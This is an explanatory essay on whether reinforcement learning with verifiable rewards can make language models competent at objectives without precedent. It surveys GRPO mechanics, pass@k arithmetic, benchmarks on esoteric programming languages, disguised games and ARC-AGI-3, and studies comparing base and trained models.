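# Can reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards make a language model competent at any objective?

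## What are verifiable rewards, and what counts as an objective without precedent?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a language model attempts a task many times, a program called the verifier scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The verifier might run tests on a piece of code or compare a final answer with the correct one. Developers have used RLVR mostly for mathematics and programming, on which people have written an enormous amount, but the objective can be anything a program can score, including one that nobody has ever pursued in writing. Whether training would make the model good at such an objective is an open question.

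In September 2026, *Witness* (2026) introduced puzzles on a two-dimensional grid whose rules the player normally has to work out by trying things. Giving Anthropic's Opus 5 the rules removed most of the difficulty, raising its score from 59.9 to 97.8 on a scale that compares the efficiency of its moves with a human player's. An open-weight model with 27 billion parameters gained only 2.1 points from the same help and still played badly. The researchers then trained this model by reinforcement learning on puzzles of the same general type, and its score on a private test rose from 2.1 to 5.4.

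So training more than doubled the score, but the score remained very low. The training may have been too short or the model too small, or these puzzles may need something that scored attempts can't supply. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly the opposite result on other invented puzzles. Training took a model of 4 billion parameters from no solutions to a full score on one family of puzzles from Manufactoria, a factory-building game. Whether the two results conflict depends on what the training does with a score and how new each puzzle was to the model.

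### Pretraining, prompting and demonstrations

A language model takes the text so far, broken into chunks called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It writes a whole answer by repeatedly predicting the next token, as Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Pretraining sets these probabilities by running the model over a vast body of text and, at each point, adjusting its parameters (the numbers inside it) to make the actual next token more probable. The result is called a base model.

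Prompting does not change the model's parameters. The user puts instructions, rules or worked examples in the model's input, and what the model learns from them lasts only while they remain in its context. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this learning at query time from learning during training, and sees a growing role for learning at query time.

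Supervised fine-tuning changes the parameters again, by training the model to reproduce demonstrations of good answers token by token. This stage produces instruction-tuned models, which follow requests in a chat. If nobody has pursued an objective, however, there are no good answers to collect. RLVR needs only a way to recognise success, but its feedback contains less information. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the verifier's feedback as weak but scalable, and the labels of supervised fine-tuning as richer. A demonstration specifies every token of a solution, while a pass or fail is a single judgement on an attempt that may be thousands of tokens long.

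### From a score to an update

In each round of RLVR, the trainer picks a prompt, such as a request for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, and has the model write a group of answers. The answers differ because the model samples each token at random according to its probabilities. The verifier gives each answer a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. An update then shifts the parameters to make the correct answers more probable and the incorrect ones less probable. The next round starts from the updated model.

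The primes example comes from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The verifier is a few lines of code that extract the final number and compare it with 77, without checking the reasoning. For a programming task, the verifier runs tests. A Fibonacci function, for example, has to return 0, 1 and 55 for the inputs 0, 1 and 10, and any function that passes earns the reward, however it is written. Training may revisit the same problems hundreds or thousands of times, while ordinary instruction tuning makes one or two passes.

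A verifier doesn't need to contain the answer. In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 training environments, each with a prompt template, a program that generates problems, and a verifier. Their Sudoku verifier only checks that the finished grid obeys the rules, so it accepts any valid solution and never has to find one. This matters for objectives without precedent because the trainer only has to tell success from failure, which for many problems is far easier than knowing how to succeed.

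The name dates from 2024, but the idea is older. Lambert, who was on the team that coined the name, recalls that the method was going to be called "reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards". That phrase fits mathematics, where each problem has one true answer, but it fits programming less well, since many different programs can be correct. Updating a model according to whether its answer was right is close to the textbook definition of reinforcement learning, and a line of work called STaR (the self-taught reasoner) was already training language models on correct answers in 2022. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to deploy this kind of training successfully.

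In symbols, the training looks for a model π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the model samples, and r is the verifier's score. The first term is the expected score, which is the share of attempts that succeed when scores are 1 or 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have drifted from those of π₀, the model that training started from, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) state the objective in this form in *DéjàQ*.

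If competence at a strange objective requires behavior far from anything the starting model does, a penalty for moving away from that model makes competence harder to reach. Some researchers leave the penalty out. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) did so because two copies of the model would not fit in the memory of two graphics processors. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), however, training without a penalty collapsed when rewards were sparse and came only at the end of an attempt, although the penalty there kept the model close to its own recent version rather than to its starting point.

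### The GRPO advantage

The objective leaves open how to turn a handful of scores into an update. A common answer is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. The older algorithm that it modifies trains a second model, typically about as large as the first, to predict what score to expect, and then treats an answer as good if it beats the prediction. GRPO does away with the second model and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. (In the original experiments a trained reward model did the scoring. RLVR puts a verifier in its place.) Attempt i receives an advantage

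Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

where rᵢ is its score and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores in the group. Every token of the attempt gets the same advantage. A positive value pushes the probability of those tokens up and a negative value pushes it down, so a clumsy step in a successful answer gains as much as the step that solved the problem.

Suppose the model makes four attempts and the verifier scores them 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, so the success is 0.75 above it and each failure is 0.25 below. When every score is 1 or 0, the standard deviation of a group of G attempts with k successes is √(k(G − k))/G, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Here it is √3/4, or about 0.433. Dividing each attempt's difference from the mean by the standard deviation gives the success an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58, and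 the four advantages add up to zero.

If all four attempts fail, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. The same happens if all four succeed. Bay and Yearick prove that the length of a prompt's update is proportional to σ, so it is greatest when the group splits evenly between passes and failures, and zero when every attempt gets the same score. A model that never succeeds at an objective therefore learns nothing from a pass-or-fail score, however many groups of attempts it makes.

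Dividing by σ gives rare successes a larger advantage. One correct answer among eight receives an advantage of 2.65, while each correct answer in an evenly split group receives 1. *What Broke & Why* (2026) treats this as a bias, because it inflates advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong, relative to prompts with an even split. A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and keeps only the score minus the mean. The bias could help with an unfamiliar objective, since early successes are bound to be rare. In a controlled simulation by Bay and Yearick, GRPO with the division raised success on the hardest prompts, where Dr. GRPO stalled. Two experiments that both used "GRPO" may well differ in whether they divide by σ.

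How rare a success can be before the method runs dry is something one can calculate. Researchers describe a model's reach with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With a success rate of 1%, pass@1 is 1%, pass@8 is about 8% and pass@128 is about 72%. Pass@k is also the chance that a GRPO group of k attempts contains any success to learn from, so at a 1% success rate more than nine in ten groups of eight contain none. A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a true success rate of 2% would still fail 128 attempts out of 128 about one time in thirteen.

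### Four kinds of novelty

An objective is unprecedented when human text contains few or no examples of anyone pursuing it successfully. Precedent is a matter of degree, and objectives can lack it in different ways.

The shallowest kind of novelty is new wording. Röpke and colleagues start from a school problem in which a fog bank takes 256 minutes to cover every 9 miles of a city 72 miles across. They have a language model rewrite it as a scientific experiment on a field measured in kilometres, but the answer is still 2,048 minutes, by the same two steps of arithmetic.

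When a task has new rules, its facts are invented, and the model must take them from the prompt or find them by trial. The method of solution may still be ordinary. In a small task from *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a table gives the pair of digits to write in place of each 1 and each 2, and the model applies it to a string of six digits. The model could not have learned the table's contents from a book, but looking things up in a table is familiar. There are only 16 possible tables and 64 possible strings, and the tables recur between training and test, so the "unseen" test problems are only new pairings of things the model has already met.

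A new combination requires several known skills at once. Sun and colleagues trained models to write programs that simulate a ball bouncing inside a polygon. Some training problems had a rotating container and others had a rotating object, while the test problems had both.

A new kind of solution is the hardest to define. The same researchers give the example of a set of special starting positions from which the motion repeats exactly, such as straight up and down with no sideways drift. They expect the solver to find an unconventional approach there. They borrow the distinction from Margaret Boden's typology of creativity, which also includes an exploratory kind that extends a known skill to a harder case, such as an octagon after a hexagon. That seems closer to continuing a familiar task than to pursuing an objective without precedent, though the boundary isn't clear.

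An invented game nearly always has new rules, but it is much harder to show that winning it takes a new kind of solution.

### Standing in for an unknown corpus

No outsider can prove that a task is absent from a model's training data. Most developers of leading models don't publish that data, and even if they did, a text search would find only matching strings and could miss the same idea expressed in other words. To keep test questions out of their mathematics corpus, Shao and colleagues removed any passage that shared ten consecutive words with a benchmark. The two versions of the fog problem above share at most eight consecutive words, so a filter of that kind would miss the rewritten one.

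Researchers use proxies instead, such as inventing the task. Sun and colleagues argue that Manufactoria puzzles are new to any model because the original game's solutions survived only as images on old websites, and because they devised the puzzles and the programming syntax themselves. This is good evidence that the rules are new, but weaker evidence that the puzzles require a new kind of solution, since Sun and colleagues also note that the underlying logic resembles building finite-state automata, a standard topic in computer science.

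Another proxy for novelty is a lack of overlap between data sets. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) used chess models pretrained on a known corpus of human games. That corpus, the training puzzles and the test puzzles shared no board positions, though a new position can still be solved with a familiar tactic.

Some studies cite the starting model's failure over many attempts as evidence that an objective is without precedent. But failure is a sign of difficulty, and difficult tasks can be thoroughly documented. Competition programming is covered widely on the internet, yet Sun and colleagues note that in 2025 GPT-5 solved only 2% of the hardest tier of one such benchmark.

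The cleanest way to control how much precedent an objective has is to write the whole pretraining corpus. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) trained small models from scratch on 9 million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The researchers could set how often the corpus showed a player switching to the hammer after two failures with the key, from once in 23 such decisions down to once in 23,000. The setup is less realistic, however, because the main models had 10.7 million parameters and knew only a tiny templated language. They lacked the many partly relevant skills that a model trained on the web brings to an unusual task.

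Suppose a model trained on verifiable rewards becomes able to pursue an objective with very little precedent. The base model may already have had the competence, and the rewards only made it dependable. Optimization may instead have created it, using many scored attempts to build up a procedure that the base model did not have in any usable form. Or optimization may have assembled it by combining parts that pretraining had supplied separately. Which explanation is right bears on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what it could ultimately want.

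## How well do prompted models handle tasks with little precedent?

Reward training seems most useful for tasks that a model can't do from a description alone. In March 2026 there were many such tasks. Leading models failed to write simple programs in obscure languages and scored below 1% on games that ordinary people could finish. By September the best systems had nearly perfect scores on both, partly because newer models were stronger and partly because researchers had begun letting the models run code and keep a record of their reasoning.

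### Programming in obscure languages

In *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) gave five leading models 80 short programming problems, ranging from adding two integers to finding the longest increasing run of numbers in a list. The top models solved all 80 in both Python and JavaScript. They were then asked for the same programs in five deliberately awkward languages. Brainfuck programs use eight one-character commands to move along a tape of memory cells and change the numbers in them. A Befunge-98 program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move across it in any direction. Whitespace uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. Unlambda programs are built from a few basic functions.

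Each prompt contained the language's documentation, and a problem counted as solved only if the program passed all six tests. No model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of these languages on a single try. Every model scored zero on Whitespace. Sharma and Chopra report that adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by 0.8 percentage points on average, but the scores in their table give an average closer to 0.3. With or without examples, the models solved only problems from the easiest quarter. GPT-5.4 achieved the best result from any prompting method, 11.2% on Befunge-98, when it could see what its program did and revise it up to five times.

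Giving GPT-5.4 eight independent attempts at each problem raised its average across the five languages only from 1.5% to 2.5%. Training on these problems with GRPO in the same setting would be difficult, because nearly every group of eight attempts would contain no success.

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse to scarcity. GitHub lists about 685,000 repositories tagged with Python, 2,028 with Brainfuck and 11 with Shakespeare. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the models did best in Befunge-98, which has fewer repositories than Whitespace (86 against 125). Programs in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 usually ran but often computed the wrong thing, while 70–100% of attempts in the other three languages failed before running. Some Whitespace programs contained visible characters, which the language doesn't allow.

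Only the notation was unfamiliar here. Sorting a list is a very well documented task, so the models faced new rules but did not need a new kind of solution.

In June, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let six coding agents work more as a programmer would (*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*). The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times, reuse their own files from one problem to the next, and make three submissions per problem. The researchers dropped Unlambda because its interpreter was too slow. The table gives the percentage of the 80 problems that each agent solved.

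| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 86.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 | 66.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 24.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 11.3 |

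Both studies tested GPT-5.4. With tools, its score on Whitespace rose from 0% to 100% without further training. Tools didn't help every model as much, however. Kimi K2.5 scores within two points of GPT-5.4 on a standard test of fixing bugs in real Python projects, but here it was 88 points behind.

On Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the two strongest agents mostly stopped writing the unfamiliar language. Opus 4.6 began by writing Brainfuck by hand, but its fourth program, a 1,884-byte attempt to add two integers, failed. It then wrote a small Python library that tracked the memory cells and generated Brainfuck code. The resulting 24,500-byte program passed, and the agent kept using the library for the problems that followed. The model had turned a task with little precedent into writing Python, which has an enormous amount of precedent.

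When Sharma and colleagues barred the agents from using generators, GPT-5.4 fell from 79 solved Brainfuck problems to 29, and Opus 4.6 from 64 to 27. Scores on Befunge-98 also dropped sharply. The ban took away the agents' command line as well, so the fall may exaggerate how much the generators themselves contributed. GPT-5.4 did about as well when it had to write its generators in a language other than Python, solving 77 problems with JavaScript and 79 with Rust. On the project's website, Sharma and colleagues say that the ban barely affected results on Whitespace and Shakespeare because the agents already solved those problems without generators. That is a little odd for Whitespace, because their paper describes Opus 4.6 writing an 84-line generator for it before attempting the first problem.

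Even under the ban, GPT-5.4 solved 36% of the Brainfuck problems, compared with a best result of 6.2% in the earlier study. The generators therefore explain a lot of the improvement but not all of it, and the experiment doesn't show what caused the rest.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the weaker agents did worse only because they hadn't thought of the strategy. They told the agents to build a generator, reuse its parts and test locally. Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 Brainfuck problems with or without this advice. When the researchers also supplied working helper code, with no solved problems in it, Sonnet solved 64 and GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only went from 4 to 7. Allowing more test runs similarly produced large gains for Opus 4.6 and almost none for Haiku.

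Similarly, only the stronger model gained much from being told the rules of the *Witness* puzzles. The weaker models seem to lack the ability to carry out a plan over many exact steps. Reward training is more promising for teaching this ability than for supplying a missing fact, because a verifier can score whether the plan worked.

### Renamed, rearranged and disguised games

Researchers can change how familiar a game looks without changing its logic. In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk gave four models the complete rules of 35 games, written in a formal logic language, and asked them to predict the position after a given move. The strongest model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got every detail of the next position right 95.6% of the time, but only 73.4% of the time after five moves in a row. When asked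 for all the legal moves in a position, it gave a complete and correct list in 83.9% of cases overall and only 15% in chess.

The researchers then replaced meaningful names in the rules, such as "capture", with other symbols. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy over five moves fell to 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. Dictionary words probably lowered accuracy the most because their ordinary meanings interfered. Świechowski and colleagues describe the overall decline as mild, which seems fair for Gemini but not for GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model whose accuracy fell from 38.9% to 8.3% or lower. Renaming lowered accuracy more over longer sequences. With numbered placeholders, Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop grew from 9 percentage points at one move to 18 at ten.

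One error in this study bears directly on strange objectives. In a trading game called *farmers*, the written rules happened to omit a restriction that common sense would suggest, so that players kept goods they would normally have lost. The models applied the restriction anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked about it, but still played out the moves as though the rule were there. A model with strong expectations about how such games work may follow them even where the task departs from them. (These tests measured only whether the models followed the rules. Nobody had to win.)

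In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) kept both the rules and the names but changed the positions. They collected 500 well-known positions that had each occurred at least a thousand times in a database of masters' games, generated another 500 by playing ten random moves for each side, and created a final 500 by placing pieces at random on the board. They asked each model for the strongest move.

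Gemini 3 Flash proposed an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves, and 51.6% of the scattered ones. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. This is striking because a bishop moves the same way wherever it stands. Answers in malformed notation also counted as illegal, and based on the published totals, they must account for at least a third of Opus 4.6's failures in the scattered positions. Still, the pattern held when the researchers scored the same answers in a second chess notation.

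Both models were running at their lowest reasoning settings. Pleiss and colleagues tested the effect of more reasoning on GPT-5. They used a chess engine to measure how much each move worsened the model's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted illegal moves as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning cut the average loss in scattered positions by about 65% compared with minimal reasoning. But the average was still 299 per move, roughly the value of a knight or bishop, compared with 12 in well-known positions. The model also used five times as many tokens on the scattered positions.

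Scattered positions may just be harder to play, and the study had no human players for comparison, so Pleiss and colleagues put more weight on the illegal moves than on the quality of the legal ones. Their wider conclusion, that reasoning mainly helps a model exploit what it has memorized, goes further than the data support, because a 65% reduction is a large gain in the positions where memory should be least useful.

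Disguising a game had much less effect on strong models. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe as a game in which two players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is equivalent to tic-tac-toe because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15. In another version, every number was five higher. A third version presented the game as a story about crossing a river in three jumps.

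Gemini 3.1 Pro played perfectly in every version, and GPT-5.4 and the open-weight GLM-5.2 came close. The effects on smaller models were uneven. When the numbers were five higher, the share of optimal moves fell from 88.0% to 78.5% for GPT-5 nano and from 90.1% to 77.9% for GPT-OSS 120B, but rose from 95.6% to 99.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Only about a quarter of Flash Lite's reasoning summaries mentioned tic-tac-toe. It may have recognised the game more often than that, but its improvement doesn't look like recall of memorised positions. Rada and Lisý disguised Nim, a game of taking objects from piles, in similar ways, and they describe performance as largely unchanged across the disguises. The models wrote more per move as the disguises became harder to see through.

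The same three strong models then lost at Connect Four. Each played ten games against a program that picks its moves by simulating 5,000 possible continuations, and none won any. On average they lasted between 6 and 14 of their own moves, compared with at least 20 when both sides play perfectly. Connect Four is a popular children's game with a well-known solution, so unfamiliarity can't explain the losses. The more likely cause is the need to look many moves ahead against an opponent. If a researcher had invented Connect Four for the experiment, they might easily have blamed the same losses on its novelty.

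Across these studies, unfamiliarity lowered performance most when a model had little opportunity to reason, had to track many changes exactly, or was weak to begin with. It had very little effect on the strongest reasoning models in tic-tac-toe, a game small enough to work through from its rules.

### Games with no stated rules or goals

Unlike these tests, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) also withholds from the model what counts as success. It consists of small games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell, and must work out by trial and error what the controls do, how the objects behave and how to finish a level. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Scores depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people who tried the same game.

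To make the games novel, the designers avoided numbers, letters and recognisable pictures, and looked for rules unlike those of existing video games. They also compared the new games with each other, and considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half the length of two separate solutions. Random play had to fail on every level after the tutorial, even over a million steps. The rules are new, but the games still rely on basic notions that people bring with them, such as objects, gravity and symmetry.

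In March 2026, people could solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games, while frontier AI systems scored below 1%. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differed because the model was run with different harnesses, the software that passes observations to the model and its actions back to the game.

With ARC Prize's standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, this harness replaces the older part with a condensed version (compaction). Neither feature supplies information about the games.

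OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why this matters. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. At each move, the model had to work out the game again from a shrinking list of past actions and brief comments. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games, while cutting its output to about a sixth. OpenAI has an interest in a setup that raises its scores, but ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, found a larger gain in percentage points with Astra.

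It isn't clear which feature raised the score most. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. A model in that setting probably has little hidden reasoning to preserve, so much of the gain may come from keeping a better record of the game.

ARC Prize now publishes both scores, and thinks a truly general system should manage with the standard harness. But the higher score seems more relevant to whether a model can pick up an unfamiliar objective, because the people who set the human baseline could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier.

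Apart from the change in memory, the models themselves also improved between March and September. OpenAI reported benchmark scores of 0.4% for GPT-5.5 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while Astra scored 62.7% even without the adapter. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems able to finish the games would still need far more exploration than people, but Astra did not. In the standard harness, Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand, recording the lengths of moving parts, the coordinates of controls and the order in which to use them.

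In August, NVIDIA (2026) also raised Claude Opus 5's score from a 30% baseline to 100% by running it inside an agent system called AVO. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a provider adapter. Tufa Labs won that year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using an open-source system that can run offline.

ARC-AGI-3 no longer shows a limit on how well the best systems can play unfamiliar games, but it tests only a narrow kind of unfamiliarity. ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, and that each has a definite goal to discover.

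### The training behind a prompted model

The strong results all came from models that had already been through extensive reinforcement learning, such as GPT-5.4, Opus 5 and Astra. Their performance on these tasks relied on parameters that earlier rewards had shaped, not on pretraining alone.

OpenAI says that it trains its models to reason in private messages, to keep those messages in the conversation, and to continue from a summary when space runs out. Turning on the two harness settings therefore put GPT-5.6 Sol back in the conditions it had been trained for. Some of its apparent ability to learn a new game may be a practised routine for long tasks, in which it tries something, writes down what happened and revises the plan.

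The Python generators have the same problem. Sharma and Chopra point out that mainstream programming languages are common in pretraining text and heavily reinforced afterward. A model that handles Brainfuck by writing and debugging Python is using a skill that earlier reinforcement learning probably strengthened. Its success shows that a trained skill can serve an unfamiliar purpose, but not that the base model could have done the same.

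Some direct evidence suggests that prompting a base model is not enough for tasks with little precedent. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that in March 2026 base models still did poorly on the first ARC benchmark, a set of static grid puzzles that take people about 30 seconds each. Progress on it began with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. The paper concludes that such models can automate a domain when the base model knows enough about it and the domain supplies exact feedback on correctness. Competence would then depend quite closely on what developers had chosen to train.

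Astra's result is some evidence against this view, since the private games were supposed to be unlike anything in training, but it is uncertain how different they were. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think on older ARC puzzles, the foundation noticed the model using the benchmark's number-to-colour code, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model. It also warned that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers by program and train on the results. A developer could do the same with small grid games, and that training might improve a model's performance on the private games.

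Pleiss and colleagues call their low-reasoning configurations "base models", but lowering a model's reasoning setting doesn't undo the changes that reinforcement learning made to its parameters. The poor chess these configurations play in scattered positions is therefore weak evidence about what pretraining provides.

Low scores are just as hard to interpret. GPT-5.4 scored zero on Whitespace until it could run code, so a failure in one setup doesn't establish that the model lacks the competence, or that training would have to create it. To find out what rewards add, researchers have to compare the base model with the trained one, giving both the same tools and enough attempts to catch rare successes.

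## Does reinforcement learning only make existing solutions more likely?

On the amplification view, a base model already produces correct solutions occasionally, and RLVR only makes them more likely, without enabling the model to solve new problems. The best-known comparison of this kind supports that view. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after training.

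### Curves that cross

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues tested four base models, Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They also tested versions of these models that an open-source project had already trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, rewarding only correct final answers. The six benchmarks ranged from grade-school word problems (GSM8K) to the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). The prompts contained no worked examples.

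The trained models did much better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the largest base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at 128 attempts. Two other trained models, known for their high AIME scores, were nearly 30 points ahead of their base models at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts. The starting models also overtook the trained ones in programming and in mathematics with diagrams, although these starting models had already had some fine-tuning.

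Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose that before training, a model has a 1% chance per attempt of solving each problem in a set. Its pass@1 is 1%, and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt of solving each problem in 80% of the set, and no chance of solving the rest. Its pass@1 is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, but its pass@256 is only about 80%, because extra attempts can't help with problems it never solves. The pass@k curves before and after training cross at about 160 attempts.

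*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly this pattern on puzzles about family relationships. The study compared a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a version trained with ProRL, a long course of reinforcement learning. On a single attempt, the trained version solved 84% of the puzzles and the starting model solved 14%. With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, however, the starting model solved all of them and the trained version solved 88%.

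### Looking for solutions the base model lacked

A trained model with a lower pass@256 than its base model could still solve some problems that the base model cannot, so Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model had missed.

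A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the correct responses to the hardest problems, those a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, after the researchers removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model had sound solutions for five of six problems (leaving out one ambiguous case), and the trained model for four of six.

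They then asked how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. Their measure was perplexity, which for an answer of T tokens is

PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

A perplexity of 2 means that the model gave the actual tokens an average probability of one half (geometric mean). Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own answers, which suggests that the base model would readily write solutions like them.

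This check covered only two AIME problems, with 16 answers from each model. Perplexity also averages over every token, so a single improbable step may barely change it. If a model gives 999 tokens of a solution a probability of 0.8 each, and one decisive token a probability of 1 in 10,000, the perplexity is 1.26, compared with 1.25 without the improbable token. The AIME results fit Yue and colleagues' conclusion that all the trained models' reasoning paths already exist in the base models, but they don't establish it as a general rule.

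### Six algorithms and one teacher

Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems with six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, and tested the results on 821 others. Pass@1 rose from 10.2% to between 23.8% and 28.1%, while pass@256 was 69.1% for the base model and between 67.0% and 69.7% for the trained ones. On MATH500, an easier benchmark, all six trained models finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts. At this stage of training, none of the algorithms had much changed how many problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, though a better algorithm might.

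The narrowing came when they kept going. The table shows what happened with GRPO, in percentages.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The last 300 steps raised pass@1 by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 points on the test problems, while test pass@256 fell by more than 4. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 improved coverage slightly. Making the trained model's output as random as the base model's also helped a little but did not close the gap. A small penalty for drifting from the base model left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower, which is surprising because the penalty is meant to preserve the base model's behavior.

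Even at making existing solutions more likely, these algorithms are far from perfect. If a trained model can solve only the problems that the base model solves at least once in 256 attempts (its pass@256), a perfect algorithm would train the model to reach that score with one attempt per problem. All six algorithms fell more than 40 points short on the test problems.

Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, gave a different result. After training on DeepSeek-R1's output, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved more problems at every number of attempts, so it was large enough to learn more than it already knew. Wu and colleagues report a similar contrast between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same base model. On Minerva, with 256 attempts per problem, the supervised version gained 28 problems and lost 18 relative to the base model, while the reinforcement-trained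 version gained 12 and lost 34.

But when an objective is unprecedented, there is no stronger model to copy. Also, DeepSeek-R1 itself learned to reason at length partly through reinforcement learning, so some of what the smaller model learned from it may have originally come from rewards.

### When the pretraining data are known

Qwen2.5's pretraining data are not public, so it is hard to tell where a trained model's solutions came from. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on open mathematical data. The data included up to three collections of solved problems, each with a recognisable style. TinyGSM has short Python programs, OpenMathInstruct1 has code in another format, and OpenMathInstruct2 has ordinary prose. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to GSM8K problems,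 mainly using PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO modifies, and tracked which style the model used.

Before training, the 150-million-parameter model mixed the styles. Within one pass over the training problems it had settled almost entirely on TinyGSM's, and its accuracy rose most during the same period. Late in training, pass@64 slipped a little. A stronger penalty for drift kept some prose solutions alive and held pass@64 steady, at no real cost to pass@1. (The penalty had the opposite effect on coverage in the experiment by Yue and colleagues, so its effect seems to depend on the setup.)

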